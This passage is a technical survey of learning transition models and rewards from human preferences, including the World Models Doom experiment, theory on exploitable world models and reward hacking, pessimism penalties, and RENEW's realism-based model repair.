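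To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, the number of preferences has to grow in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

Suppose the target is a shortfall of at most 20 points out of 100. If errors in the transition model account for 10 of those points, guaranteeing the target requires 4 times as many preferences as it would with a perfect model. If they account for 15 points, it requires 16 times as many, and if they account for 18, it requires 100 times as many. If they account for all 20, no number of preferences can guarantee the target. The guarantee is only an upper bound on the shortfall, so a policy may do better by luck, but asking the expert more questions does not reduce ε_T.

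Pace and colleagues counted how many preferences each method needed to get within 20 points of the best return. They compared Sim-OPRL with the better of two methods that collect preferences about recorded behaviour, and with a method that has access to the real environment.

| Environment | Recorded behaviour | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star, a problem with a handful of states | 30 | 4 | 4 |
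| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Imagined rollouts reduced the number of questions in every problem, because they could show the behaviour of policies that might be best. The method with access to the real environment could improve its transition model along the way, which helped most in the sepsis problem. In the smallest problem, performance dropped when the researchers removed the penalty for uncertain transitions, and Sim-OPRL needed more preferences when it had fewer recordings.

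The proof assumes that the expert's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and that the environment model can represent the true transition function. A simulator that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a van violates the second assumption, so ε_T would not account for this limitation.

### Preferences with reasons

ReQueST's search for informative queries is slow. On Car Racing, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) measured over three minutes of computing for each 50-step rollout, so the rater waited four hours in total. In the paper's own method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, deliberately including some unsafe driving, and the program cuts the drive into clips. With the same type of label, these clips led to a higher return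 than ReQueST's search, although the evidence for the difference was weak (p = 0.06).

DROPJ also asks for the reason behind a preference. The rater first states whether each of two clips is safe. If only one is safe, it wins with a label μ of 1. If both are safe, the rater picks the better one, which wins with a label of 0.75. Two unsafe clips count as a tie. With a label of 0.75, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A difference in safety can therefore produce a larger reward difference than a difference in speed can. The designer chooses the value 0.75, so it does not measure how strongly the rater felt. Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that these labels prioritise safety, but their proof shows only that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly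 while its predictions are uncertain.

The experiments used human raters, who took about an hour to make 500 comparisons. Over ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons, whether raters could declare a tie (p = 0.02) or not (p = 0.004). It slowed down for corners and earned a significantly lower return than the car whose raters could declare ties. A car trained on a second person's answers never touched the grass.

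The DROPJ car did only slightly worse when the researchers fitted the simulator to 25 recordings instead of 600, even though the simulator could then barely render a turn. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. Label errors did more harm when they involved unsafe clips. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little damage, but when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong, the car no longer avoided the grass.

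A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, each with its own label weight. Reducing the weight for grass from 1 to 0.98 produced a car that avoided collisions and nearly all potholes but drove on the grass more often. Reducing the weight for collisions also led to more potholes being hit, because crashes often pushed the car into them.

Raters could skip a comparison if the simulator had produced something nonsensical. Of 600 comparisons that two people examined, both skipped 172 because of such errors, ambiguity or other problems. Skipping removes images that are obviously wrong, but it would not remove a plausible false gap in a wall unless the rater knew the building.

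### Editing the scene

Even when the picture is accurate, a rater's response may be ambiguous. If someone pulls a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup, so the correction doesn't show which object mattered. The detours in BAM were ambiguous in a similar way. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person change the scene instead. A virtual robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the edit shows that the laptop was what made the motion unacceptable.

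FERRET trains a network to estimate a cost that falls from the start of each edit to the end. Unlike ReQueST, it does not need a fitted transition model to produce the picture, because the robot's motion stays the same.

In a test with a cup beside the laptop, corrections to the robot's motion taught every model to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the edits moved the laptop away, one version of FERRET, whose inputs included hand-designed measurements of the arm's position relative to each object, learned to avoid the laptop itself. Other versions, which had to learn such relations from the layout of the scene, learned to avoid too large an area. They did better at learning, from the robot's paths with open and closed cups, to avoid the laptop only while the robot carried an open cup. Ngui and colleagues produced all the training examples themselves and plan to study whether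 other people would naturally correct the scene or the robot.

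## World Models: a policy that beats its learned simulator and fails in the game

ReQueST's raters label rollouts from a learned transition model, so errors in the labels and errors in the model can mix. An experiment with the video game Doom has only model errors, because it uses no human feedback and the reward is the time the agent stays alive. It therefore isolates the risk of training a policy in an imperfect transition model, which applies to every method that plans or practises in one.

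### Training inside the model

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a Doom scenario in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute. The return is the number of steps the agent survives, and the task counts as solved when the average return over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750.

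The agent has three components. A vision network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network, which is the transition model, keeps a running summary h of what has happened so far. From z, h and the chosen action, it predicts the next z and whether the agent will die in the next frame. Its prediction is a probability distribution, because a monster may or may not fire. The third component, the controller, is the policy, and it does nothing more than compute a weighted sum:

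action = W [z, h] + b

*World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, reports that the two networks for a car-racing game had about 4.8 million adjustable parameters in total, and the controller had 867. Because the controller had so few, Ha and Schmidhuber could train it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and moves towards those with the highest return.

For Doom, World Models first recorded an agent playing at random and trained the two networks on the recordings. The controller then trained entirely in the simulated game, where the memory network's predictions replaced both the screen and the rules, and played the real game only afterwards. In the car-racing experiment, the controller trained in the real game and used the networks only to interpret what it saw, so a wrong prediction could make its inputs less useful but could not earn it any reward.

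In the first Doom experiments, the controller learned to stop the monsters' attacks in the simulator by moving in certain ways, which does not work in the real game. In some simulated games, the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller succeeded in the learned simulator but failed in the game. It could reach situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model's predictions were wrong. It could also read the model's entire hidden state, h, as if a player could look into the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements for which the model predicted no harm.

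### What randomness fixed and what it cost

The *temperature* setting, τ, controls how random the simulated game is. At a low temperature, the simulation nearly always continues in the most probable way. Above 1, unlikely events happen more often than the network predicts, so fireballs take stranger paths and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The figures after ± show the spread of the scores.

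| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulated game | Steps survived in Doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

The agent trained at the lowest temperature survived almost the full minute in simulation but less than six seconds in Doom, slightly worse than moving at random. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived in Doom for about half a minute, well above the 820 steps (about 23 seconds) of the best entry on the public leaderboard, although its simulation could not keep track of the number of monsters. A transition model can therefore get a lot wrong and still train a good policy, provided the policy does not learn to depend on the errors.

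Randomness helps because a trick usually depends on a chain of particular predictions. If it needs 20 frames in a row to turn out as predicted, and each does so 99% of the time, the trick works in 82% of attempts. At 90% per frame, it works in 12%. Stepping out of a fireball's path doesn't depend on such exact predictions. Low temperatures probably also gave the agent few fireballs to practise dodging. If the most likely outcome in most frames is that no new fireball appears, a simulation that always chooses the most likely outcome will rarely produce one.

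Raising the temperature too far makes the simulated game harder than the real one and less like it. At 1.30, the score in Doom fell to 753, barely enough to count as solving the task. The simulated scores can't be used to choose the temperature, because they fall as it rises. Only the scores from the real game show that 1.15 was the best of the five settings. Testing a few bad controllers is harmless in Doom, but with a car or a surgical robot, the simulation was supposed to avoid such tests.

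### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives model exploitation a precise definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the transition model, with the same rewards in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The false gap in the robot's wall meets this definition. In the model, the route through the gap scores 0.81 and the seven-move route scores 0.53, but in reality driving at the wall earns nothing.

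The definition copies the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), where the transitions stay fixed and the reward function varies. Two reward functions are *hackable* if one ranks π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. The reward model from the raters with the misleading camera angle could form such a pair with the true reward. It would rank parking one square short above going all the way, because the trip is shorter, while the true reward would rank going all the way higher.

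Both definitions are broader than the everyday meaning of the terms. They apply even if no one has trained a policy, and they include cases where the model estimates a mediocre policy's performance correctly but underestimates a better one's.

### Why some reversal is unavoidable

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy and every slight variation of it. For example, if the robot drives up from its starting square 60% of the time under that policy, the set must also include policies under which it does so 59.9% and 60.1% of the time, with similar variations in every other square. On such a set, every transition model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or unless either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

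The proof compares gradients of the return, which are the directions in which to change a policy's probabilities to raise the return fastest. For example, a policy might have two adjustable probabilities, x and y. In the real environment, raising x by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the return, and changing y has no effect. In the model, raising either one by 0.01 adds 0.01. Raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.02 therefore increases the real return by 0.01 but decreases the return in the model by 0.01, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

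A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, however small the difference. To avoid a reversal, they must point the same way at every policy in the set. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients agree throughout the set, the model must therefore rank all policies correctly, which is the first exception.

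The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, or to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain slight variations of their members.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for reward functions, but their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward. If every reward triples, so does the return of every policy. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities. Raising the success rate of the robot's moves from 30% to 90% increases the value of the seven-move route from about 0.12 to 0.49, a factor of four, because each slip also delays all the moves that follow. Rewards can also take any value, whereas probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The new proof avoids these differences by working with the returns themselves,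 and it yields the older theorem as a special case.

Reward functions and transition models differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For almost any such list, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is an imperfect but safe reward function, which treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee. In its counterexample, every possible transition model ranks three policies correctly. No model can be exploited, but none treats unequal policies as equal either, so there is no imperfect but safe model. The paper leaves open which finite lists do allow such a model.

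Reward hacking is in one respect the more general problem. The paper proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it too. The converse is false, because with a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, the transition model doesn't affect the ranking, but a wrong reward model can still reverse it.

### The safe horizon

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if two policies exist for which both differences in return exceed ε. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) measures roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. The model cannot be ε-exploitable as long as this number is no greater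 than the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, the root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Looking about nine times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps and always underestimates the safe horizon.

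The formula comes from a sharper form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. For a horizon of h steps, the model's estimate of any policy's return can be wrong by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This lowers the older bound from 0.9 to 0.83 at γ = 0.9, and from 99 to about 50 at γ = 0.99, when the model misplaces one percentage point of probability. If the game and the model rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. B bounds each error, so such a reversal is impossible when B is at most ε. At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

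No formula that uses only δ and ε could guarantee a longer horizon. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step until it falls into a pit, after which it earns nothing. One of its two actions is safe, and the other drops it into the pit with probability δ. If the model swaps the two actions, the reversal is as large as the lemma allows.

Most errors do less damage than the formula allows. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal was 0.66 for a model with an error of 0.81, but 4.35 for a model with a smaller error of 0.64. The formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. A third model, with an error of 0.14, reversed nothing. The example compares only policies that choose the first action equally often in every state, but it shows that the size of a model's error is a poor guide to the size of the reversal.

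The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. It does not show how large the reversal is or how likely training is to find it, and the steps in the proof can be arbitrarily small. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not strictly apply to the Doom agent, whose codes are continuous.

Using the safe horizon would require knowing δ, the model's worst error anywhere, including for actions nobody has tried. In the robot's false gap, the model gives a 90% chance of moving, but the real chance is 0. In a task with rewards at every step, a single error that large would cut the safe horizon from 11 steps to about 2, even if the model were perfect elsewhere.

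### Short rollouts and pessimism

One standard defence is to keep imagined rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) did this in *When to Trust Your Model*, which introduced an algorithm called MBPO. Each rollout begins in a state that the agent has really visited and continues for only k steps. A learned value function V estimates what would follow, so the estimated return has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

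If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 10-step rollout contains an error about 10% of the time, and a 100-step rollout about 63% of the time. Restarting from real states stops these errors from building up, but the agent learns little about places far from those it has visited, and V can be wrong too. A short rollout also doesn't protect against an error near its start. The robot begins right beside the false gap, so one imagined step is enough to take it through.

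The other standard defence is *pessimism*, which makes uncertain places unattractive. It is mainly for agents that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures the transition model's uncertainty, which MOPO estimates with an ensemble, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. *MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), uses a threshold instead. If the ensemble members disagree about an action's outcome by more than a set amount, the action leads to a low-reward state that the agent can never leave.

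The false gap makes the wrong route look better by 0.28. If u is 0.4 for the move into the wall and 0 elsewhere, any λ above 0.7 makes the robot go around. If all the networks extrapolate wrongly in the same way, u is 0 and no value of λ will make it go around.

Pessimism also limits generalisation. Suppose the wall has an open door that no recording shows. The networks may well predict correctly that the robot can drive through, but if their predictions vary as much as they do for the wall, the door gets the same penalty and the robot never uses it. R-MAX treats untried actions as maximally rewarding, so the robot would try the door. This is the better choice if bumping into a wall does no harm.

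Penalizing disagreement among estimates of future return can sharply lower the score on one task and do little harm on others, even with the same coefficient. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) added a small penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing algorithm that plans with a learned model, without retraining it. The penalty grew with the disagreement among five estimates of future return. On eight tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, the average score fell from 761 to 166. Most of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The average across the other seven fell only from 150 to 133. With BMPC, a related algorithm, the penalty lowered the reaching score from 4,125 to 2,279 but raised the average of the other seven tasks from 289 to 370.

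### When uncertainty is the wrong warning

Pessimism assumes that uncertainty marks the places an agent should avoid. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether it can warn a robot of collisions. A simulated robot had to cross an arena ten metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed them with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, but it could not directly observe how they were moving. At every step, a planner simulated 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost:

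cost = distance from the goal at the end + λ × risk

Wang compared four measures of risk with the same transition model and planner, running each setting 200 times. The measures were the transition model's uncertainty, the smallest distance to an obstacle, the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle, and the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs labelled by whether a collision followed. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

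| Measure of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Trained collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty seems to have made the robot less safe. Wang's explanation is that an obstacle in plain view is easy to predict, so the model's uncertainty is often low near one and higher in open space where it has little data. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a narrow passage over open space.

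The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence than the rest of the table. Wang's workshop paper reports no significance test for it, and a simple test that ignores the pairing of the runs gives p ≈ 0.08. The difference between uncertainty and the trained predictor at λ = 5 is much better supported (p < 0.0001).

The comparison also uses uncertainty for a purpose other than the one it serves in MOPO. MOPO's penalty is meant to keep a policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, but a robot can drive into a wall exactly as its model predicts. At λ = 0, the planner's cost contains nothing about collisions, so the three successful measures supplied a missing part of the objective. The smallest distance was also computed from a map of the obstacles' current positions, which a real robot might not have. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent sees only part of the situation and a small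 change of course can cause a crash, and expects uncertainty penalties to give more sensible results elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty cannot replace a measure of harm, but it does not show how well uncertainty protects against model exploitation.

In the same paper, training one of the models on 400 recorded runs instead of 25 cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but collisions fell only from 16% to 14%. Wang suggests that the remaining errors, such as those about hidden obstacle movement, affect all the candidate plans in much the same way. If the model is wrong by the same amount about every plan, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the plan it scores highest does not exploit its errors.

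### A case with little exploitation

Spieler and Behnke checked whether their planner, Dream-MPC, exploits errors in its learned model and found little sign that it does. Like ReQueST's agent, Dream-MPC replans as it acts, but it starts from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, they compared predicted with actual returns over three training runs with ten test episodes each and found small average differences. They credit the short horizon, apparently 15 steps in this test, and the constant replanning.

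The setting was much more favorable than in the Doom experiment. The agent kept collecting real experience while it trained, so the model kept receiving data from the places the policy visited. The search also evaluated the model only 75 times per action, compared with 120,000 for an earlier planner called PlaNet, so it had fewer chances to come across an error. Spieler and Behnke warn that the model may be less accurate in other environments. Their test would also miss a reversal in which the model underrates a better policy, since accurate predictions for the chosen policy do not rule this out.

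Uncertainty was a much better warning in Spieler and Behnke's work than in Wang's. On Dog Run, a task with a simulated dog, they measured how far five estimates of future return disagreed during an episode. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the episode's actual return was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on the planner, so episodes with more disagreement usually had lower returns. Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the error of the estimates, at between 0.46 and 0.68. Wang, however, had compared uncertainty about the next state with the distance to an obstacle, while Spieler and Behnke compared uncertainty about the return with the return itself, in situations that a trained policy reached. Uncertainty was also more useful in their work for spotting bad episodes than for choosing actions, since removing the uncertainty penalty from Dream-MPC changed the average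 score on a humanoid running task only from 531 to 524.

The supply of new data is probably the most important difference between the two agents. Short rollouts and penalties leave a false gap in the modeled wall, whereas a few recorded collisions would remove it. Where such trials are too dangerous or expensive, a person who knows the wall is solid could supply the correction instead, which is the idea behind RENEW.

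## RENEW: repairing a transition model with judgements of realism

Most people can see that a simulated robot should not pass through a wall, even if they cannot operate the robot or write down its physics. RENEW uses this ability to correct a transition model. A rater picks the more realistic of the model's imagined transitions, and this choice is used to change the model's probabilities directly. Sim-OPRL, by contrast, uses preferences only to fit a reward model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct gross errors, such as objects that vanish or move through one another, and do not expect raters to judge finer physics such as the flow of liquids.

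### Likelihood in place of reward

The general method is Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback, or DLHF, and RENEW is a version that chooses its questions. DLHF keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a clip's total reward with its *log-likelihood* ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the transition model assigns to what happens in the clip:

ℓ(A) = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a), summed over the steps of clip A

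P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

The model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the clip to which it assigns the higher probability. For one-step clips, the formula reduces to the probability of A divided by the sum of the two probabilities. The loss is the same as for a reward model.

Suppose the robot drives at the wall. Its transition model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through, 0.2 to stopping and 0.2 to sliding sideways. The rater compares the first two outcomes. The model predicts that the rater will pick passing through with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, but the rater picks stopping. The loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If the rater had picked passing through, the loss would have been −ln 0.75, or 0.29.

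A network usually computes such probabilities from one score per outcome. Training raises the score for stopping and lowers the score for passing through, both in proportion to the prediction error, here 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.5, each score moves by 0.375.

| | Before | After one update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes through the wall | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Stops at the wall | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Slides sideways | 0.20 | 0.22 |
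| Predicted preference for passing through | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Loss on this comparison | 1.39 | 0.88 |

Sliding sideways has become slightly more probable, although nobody judged it. A comparison gives information only about the ratio between two probabilities, and the other probabilities shift to fit.

The ratio can also be wrong when the world is random. On open floor, the robot moves nine times in ten and slips the other time. A sensible rater who compares the two outcomes will call the move more realistic every time, so the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of a slip approaches zero. Training on accurate labels can therefore remove real randomness from a model. In the Doom experiment, a simulator with too little randomness was the easiest to exploit.

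### Realism and task success

The wording of the question determines whether the labels repair the model or make it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that a rater asked which clip does the task better may well choose one that goes through a wall. If that honest answer went into the DLHF loss, the update would raise the probability of passing through the wall in the example from 0.60 to 0.64 instead of lowering it, reinforcing the error that a policy is most likely to exploit.

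Other work with simulated robots has the same problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, points out that judging a generated rollout means judging both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video is faithful. If a video shows a success where the real robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is. But in GigaWorld-1, one of the systems surveyed, annotators combine both judgements in a single four-level rating, so a low rating could mean a bad policy in an accurate simulation or a good policy in an inaccurate one.

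### The query loop

Most imagined transitions are already correct, so comparing them at random wastes the rater's time. RENEW starts from a pretrained ensemble of three transition models and repeats four steps:

1. Measure how much the ensemble members disagree in each possible starting state, averaged over the actions.
2. Pick starting states with a probability proportional to this disagreement, pick actions at random, and draw two or more candidate next states from the model.
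3. Ask the rater for the most realistic candidate, and pair it with each of the others.
4. Train the model on these pairs, then measure the disagreement again.

The random selection in the second step keeps some variety in the questions. RENEW needs valid starting states, but it does not train on the original model's training data, which may be private, proprietary or too large to handle.

### What a label is worth

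Bhamidipaty and colleagues first tested whether preferences can teach transitions at all by training models from scratch on small puzzles and games. A program replaced the rater and always chose the transition closer to the true one. About a million labels were needed to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, the errors were 0.018 with preferences and 0.020 with observations. This equivalence is only rough, since on a 5 by 5 sliding-tile puzzle the million labels gave a far lower error than the observations, 0.01 against 0.66.

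The need for so many labels is unsurprising, because an observed transition shows the entire next state, whereas a choice between two candidates supplies at most one bit of information. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate a million labels would take 830 to 1,390 hours.

Repairing a model that is already mostly right takes much less labelling. The researchers pretrained models of mazes on 500 recorded transitions per ensemble member and then allowed 1,600 labels, which would take a person roughly 80 to 130 minutes at the same pace. The table shows the share of transitions that each model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

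| Maze | Pretrained | Uniform queries | RENEW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Most of the improvement in the larger mazes came from using preferences at all, rather than from how RENEW chose its queries. RENEW's lead over uniform queries shrank from 6.8 percentage points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, where the confidence intervals overlap. The number of labels stayed the same while the number of squares grew sixteenfold.

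### Forgetting

Training a network on new data can overwrite what it learned before, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. On Sokoban, 100,000 labels from uniform queries raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043. With RENEW, the same number of labels lowered the error to 0.026. In one of the mazes, uniform queries also broke a few transitions that had been right, while repairing some others.

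Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that uniform queries produce many updates from inaccurate imagined transitions in places where the model was already correct. All transitions share the network's weights, so an update meant to correct one can make another less accurate. Mixing some of the original data into the training would be a safeguard, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues assume those data are unavailable. Concentrating queries on uncertain states seems to limit the damage, although they did not test this explanation separately.

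Choosing questions by uncertainty did not always help. When models learned from scratch, RENEW had little or no advantage, perhaps because an untrained model is about equally uncertain everywhere. On two control tasks with continuous states, uniform queries did better when the rater chose between two candidates. On Acrobot, the jointed pendulum, the error fell from 39.5 to 15.1 with uniform queries and to 18.6 with RENEW. With eight candidates, RENEW did better than uniform queries, at 26.3 against 36.0, but both did worse than with two. Each eight-candidate question uses seven labels from the budget, so the model gets far fewer updates. The researchers attribute RENEW's weaker result with two candidates partly to ensemble disagreement, which was a noisier sign of error in these tasks than in the puzzles.

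### When both transitions are false

RENEW draws both candidates from the model it is repairing, so both may be wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the robot passing through the wall, 0.3 to it jumping across the room and 0.1 to it stopping, which is the correct outcome. Two independent draws will both miss the correct outcome 81% of the time. If the rater sees the robot pass through the wall in one clip and jump across the room in the other, passing through may seem less absurd. With the same learning rate as before, choosing that clip raises the probability of passing through from 0.60 to 0.67 and lowers the probability of stopping from 0.10 to 0.09, so a reasonable answer makes the model's error worse.

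Letting the rater declare a tie would not solve this, because a tie in the DLHF loss pushes the two probabilities towards each other rather than lowering both. The rater would need a way to reject the pair and supply the right outcome, which is a correction rather than a preference.

A confident error is harder still to repair. Suppose all three networks wrongly give a 99% chance of passing through the wall and a 1% chance of stopping. Disagreement is 0.01 in front of the wall and in 89 other squares, and 0.30 in the remaining ten. Of 1,600 questions chosen by disagreement, about four would start in front of the wall, and the robot would drive at it in about one of those. Even then, there is only a 2% chance that exactly one of the two candidates shows the robot stopping. Uniform queries would test the wall about four times, with the same 2% chance each time.

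ReQueST's search for rollouts with high predicted reward could help find such an error, because a planned route to the goal would lead straight to the gap. Repairing the error would still require a realistic alternative for the rater to choose.

### What the experiments leave open

*RENEW* claims in its title to repair model exploitation, but it reports no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, that trains a policy in the repaired model and measures its return. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement, which they regard as the conditions that lead to exploitation. Lower error should help on average. But a 10 by 10 maze has up to 400 combinations of square and action, so at 97.2% accuracy up to about 11 of them are still wrong, and a policy can exploit a single false gap beside the goal. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026)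 recommends judging this kind of further training by whether it improves policies in the real world and preserves their ranking, and also checking for physically invalid transitions.

The program that supplied the labels never made a mistake, and it needed to know the true next state to choose. The researchers could therefore have trained directly on the true transitions in these tests. They describe the procedure as a diluted form of supervised learning, and name noisy human labels and richer observations as the most important next steps.

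Every comparison in the experiments also covered a single step. That works in a maze, where one step visibly moves the agent to another square, but a single step of a robot arm may be too short for a person to judge. Longer clips would make the error visible, but the loss treats every step of a clip alike. If the rater rejects a ten-step clip because of one impossible movement, the update also lowers the probabilities of the nine correct steps. A similar problem arose in TAMER, where it was hard to tell which action a late signal referred to.

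### Drivers as judges of traffic

The strongest objection to RENEW is that no human took part, though people have judged the realism of simulations in other projects. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) deals with the simulated traffic in which developers test self-driving cars. Other drivers are part of the tested car's environment, so a model of their behaviour is part of the transition model.

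The researchers took 500 recorded street scenes and had a traffic model generate five continuations of each. People with driving experience picked the most realistic of the five or said that none was realistic. If they said none was, the recorded continuation was ranked above all five. This avoids RENEW's problem with pairs of false transitions but requires a recording of what really happened.

Cao and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to retrain the traffic model. They kept the original training loss so that the traffic model would not raise its reward at the expense of everything else. The table shows the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road, and how far the vehicles' acceleration and jerkiness differed from recorded driving. Each row shows the results for a different instruction given to the traffic model.

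| Instruction | Failures before | Failures after | Departure before | Departure after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 45.5% | 21.4% | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 16.5% | 15.2% | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Reach a set point | 38.7% | 34.1% | 0.564 | 0.734 |

Raters evidently recognised crashes and off-road driving well enough for the reward model to learn to distinguish them from realistic driving using a few hundred scenes. The same reward model also reduced failures in two traffic models that had not produced the training clips. But the last row is a warning, because failures fell while the motion became less like recorded driving. Cao and colleagues suspect that the instruction to reach a point outweighed the training.

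A low failure rate is also an imperfect measure of realism, because real drivers sometimes crash. If raters reject every crash as unrealistic, training may remove the rare events that developers most need to test, just as it could remove the slips from the robot's floor. The study did not train or test a self-driving policy in the improved traffic.

### People as judges of generated video

Many newer transition models produce video, which gives people more to judge than squares on a grid. In *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 65 people judged videos from 14 models in settings that included robotics and driving. They cast 8,336 votes with eight labels each, or about 67,000 labels in total. Five of the eight labels concerned physics: whether objects moved without a force, deformed, passed through one another or defied gravity, and whether liquids flowed unnaturally.

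People reported irregular deformation in 12% of videos from even the highest-scoring model, and objects passing through one another in 11%. For the lowest-scoring model, the figures were 75% and 40%. Their judgements of physics correlated at only 0.28 with an established automatic benchmark of video quality, compared with 0.69 for their judgements of image quality. People therefore contributed information about physics that the automatic scores lacked.

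When Li and colleagues converted total scores into comparisons between videos, voters agreed with each other 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If one of the two answers is always right and voters err independently, each voter is right about 82% of the time.

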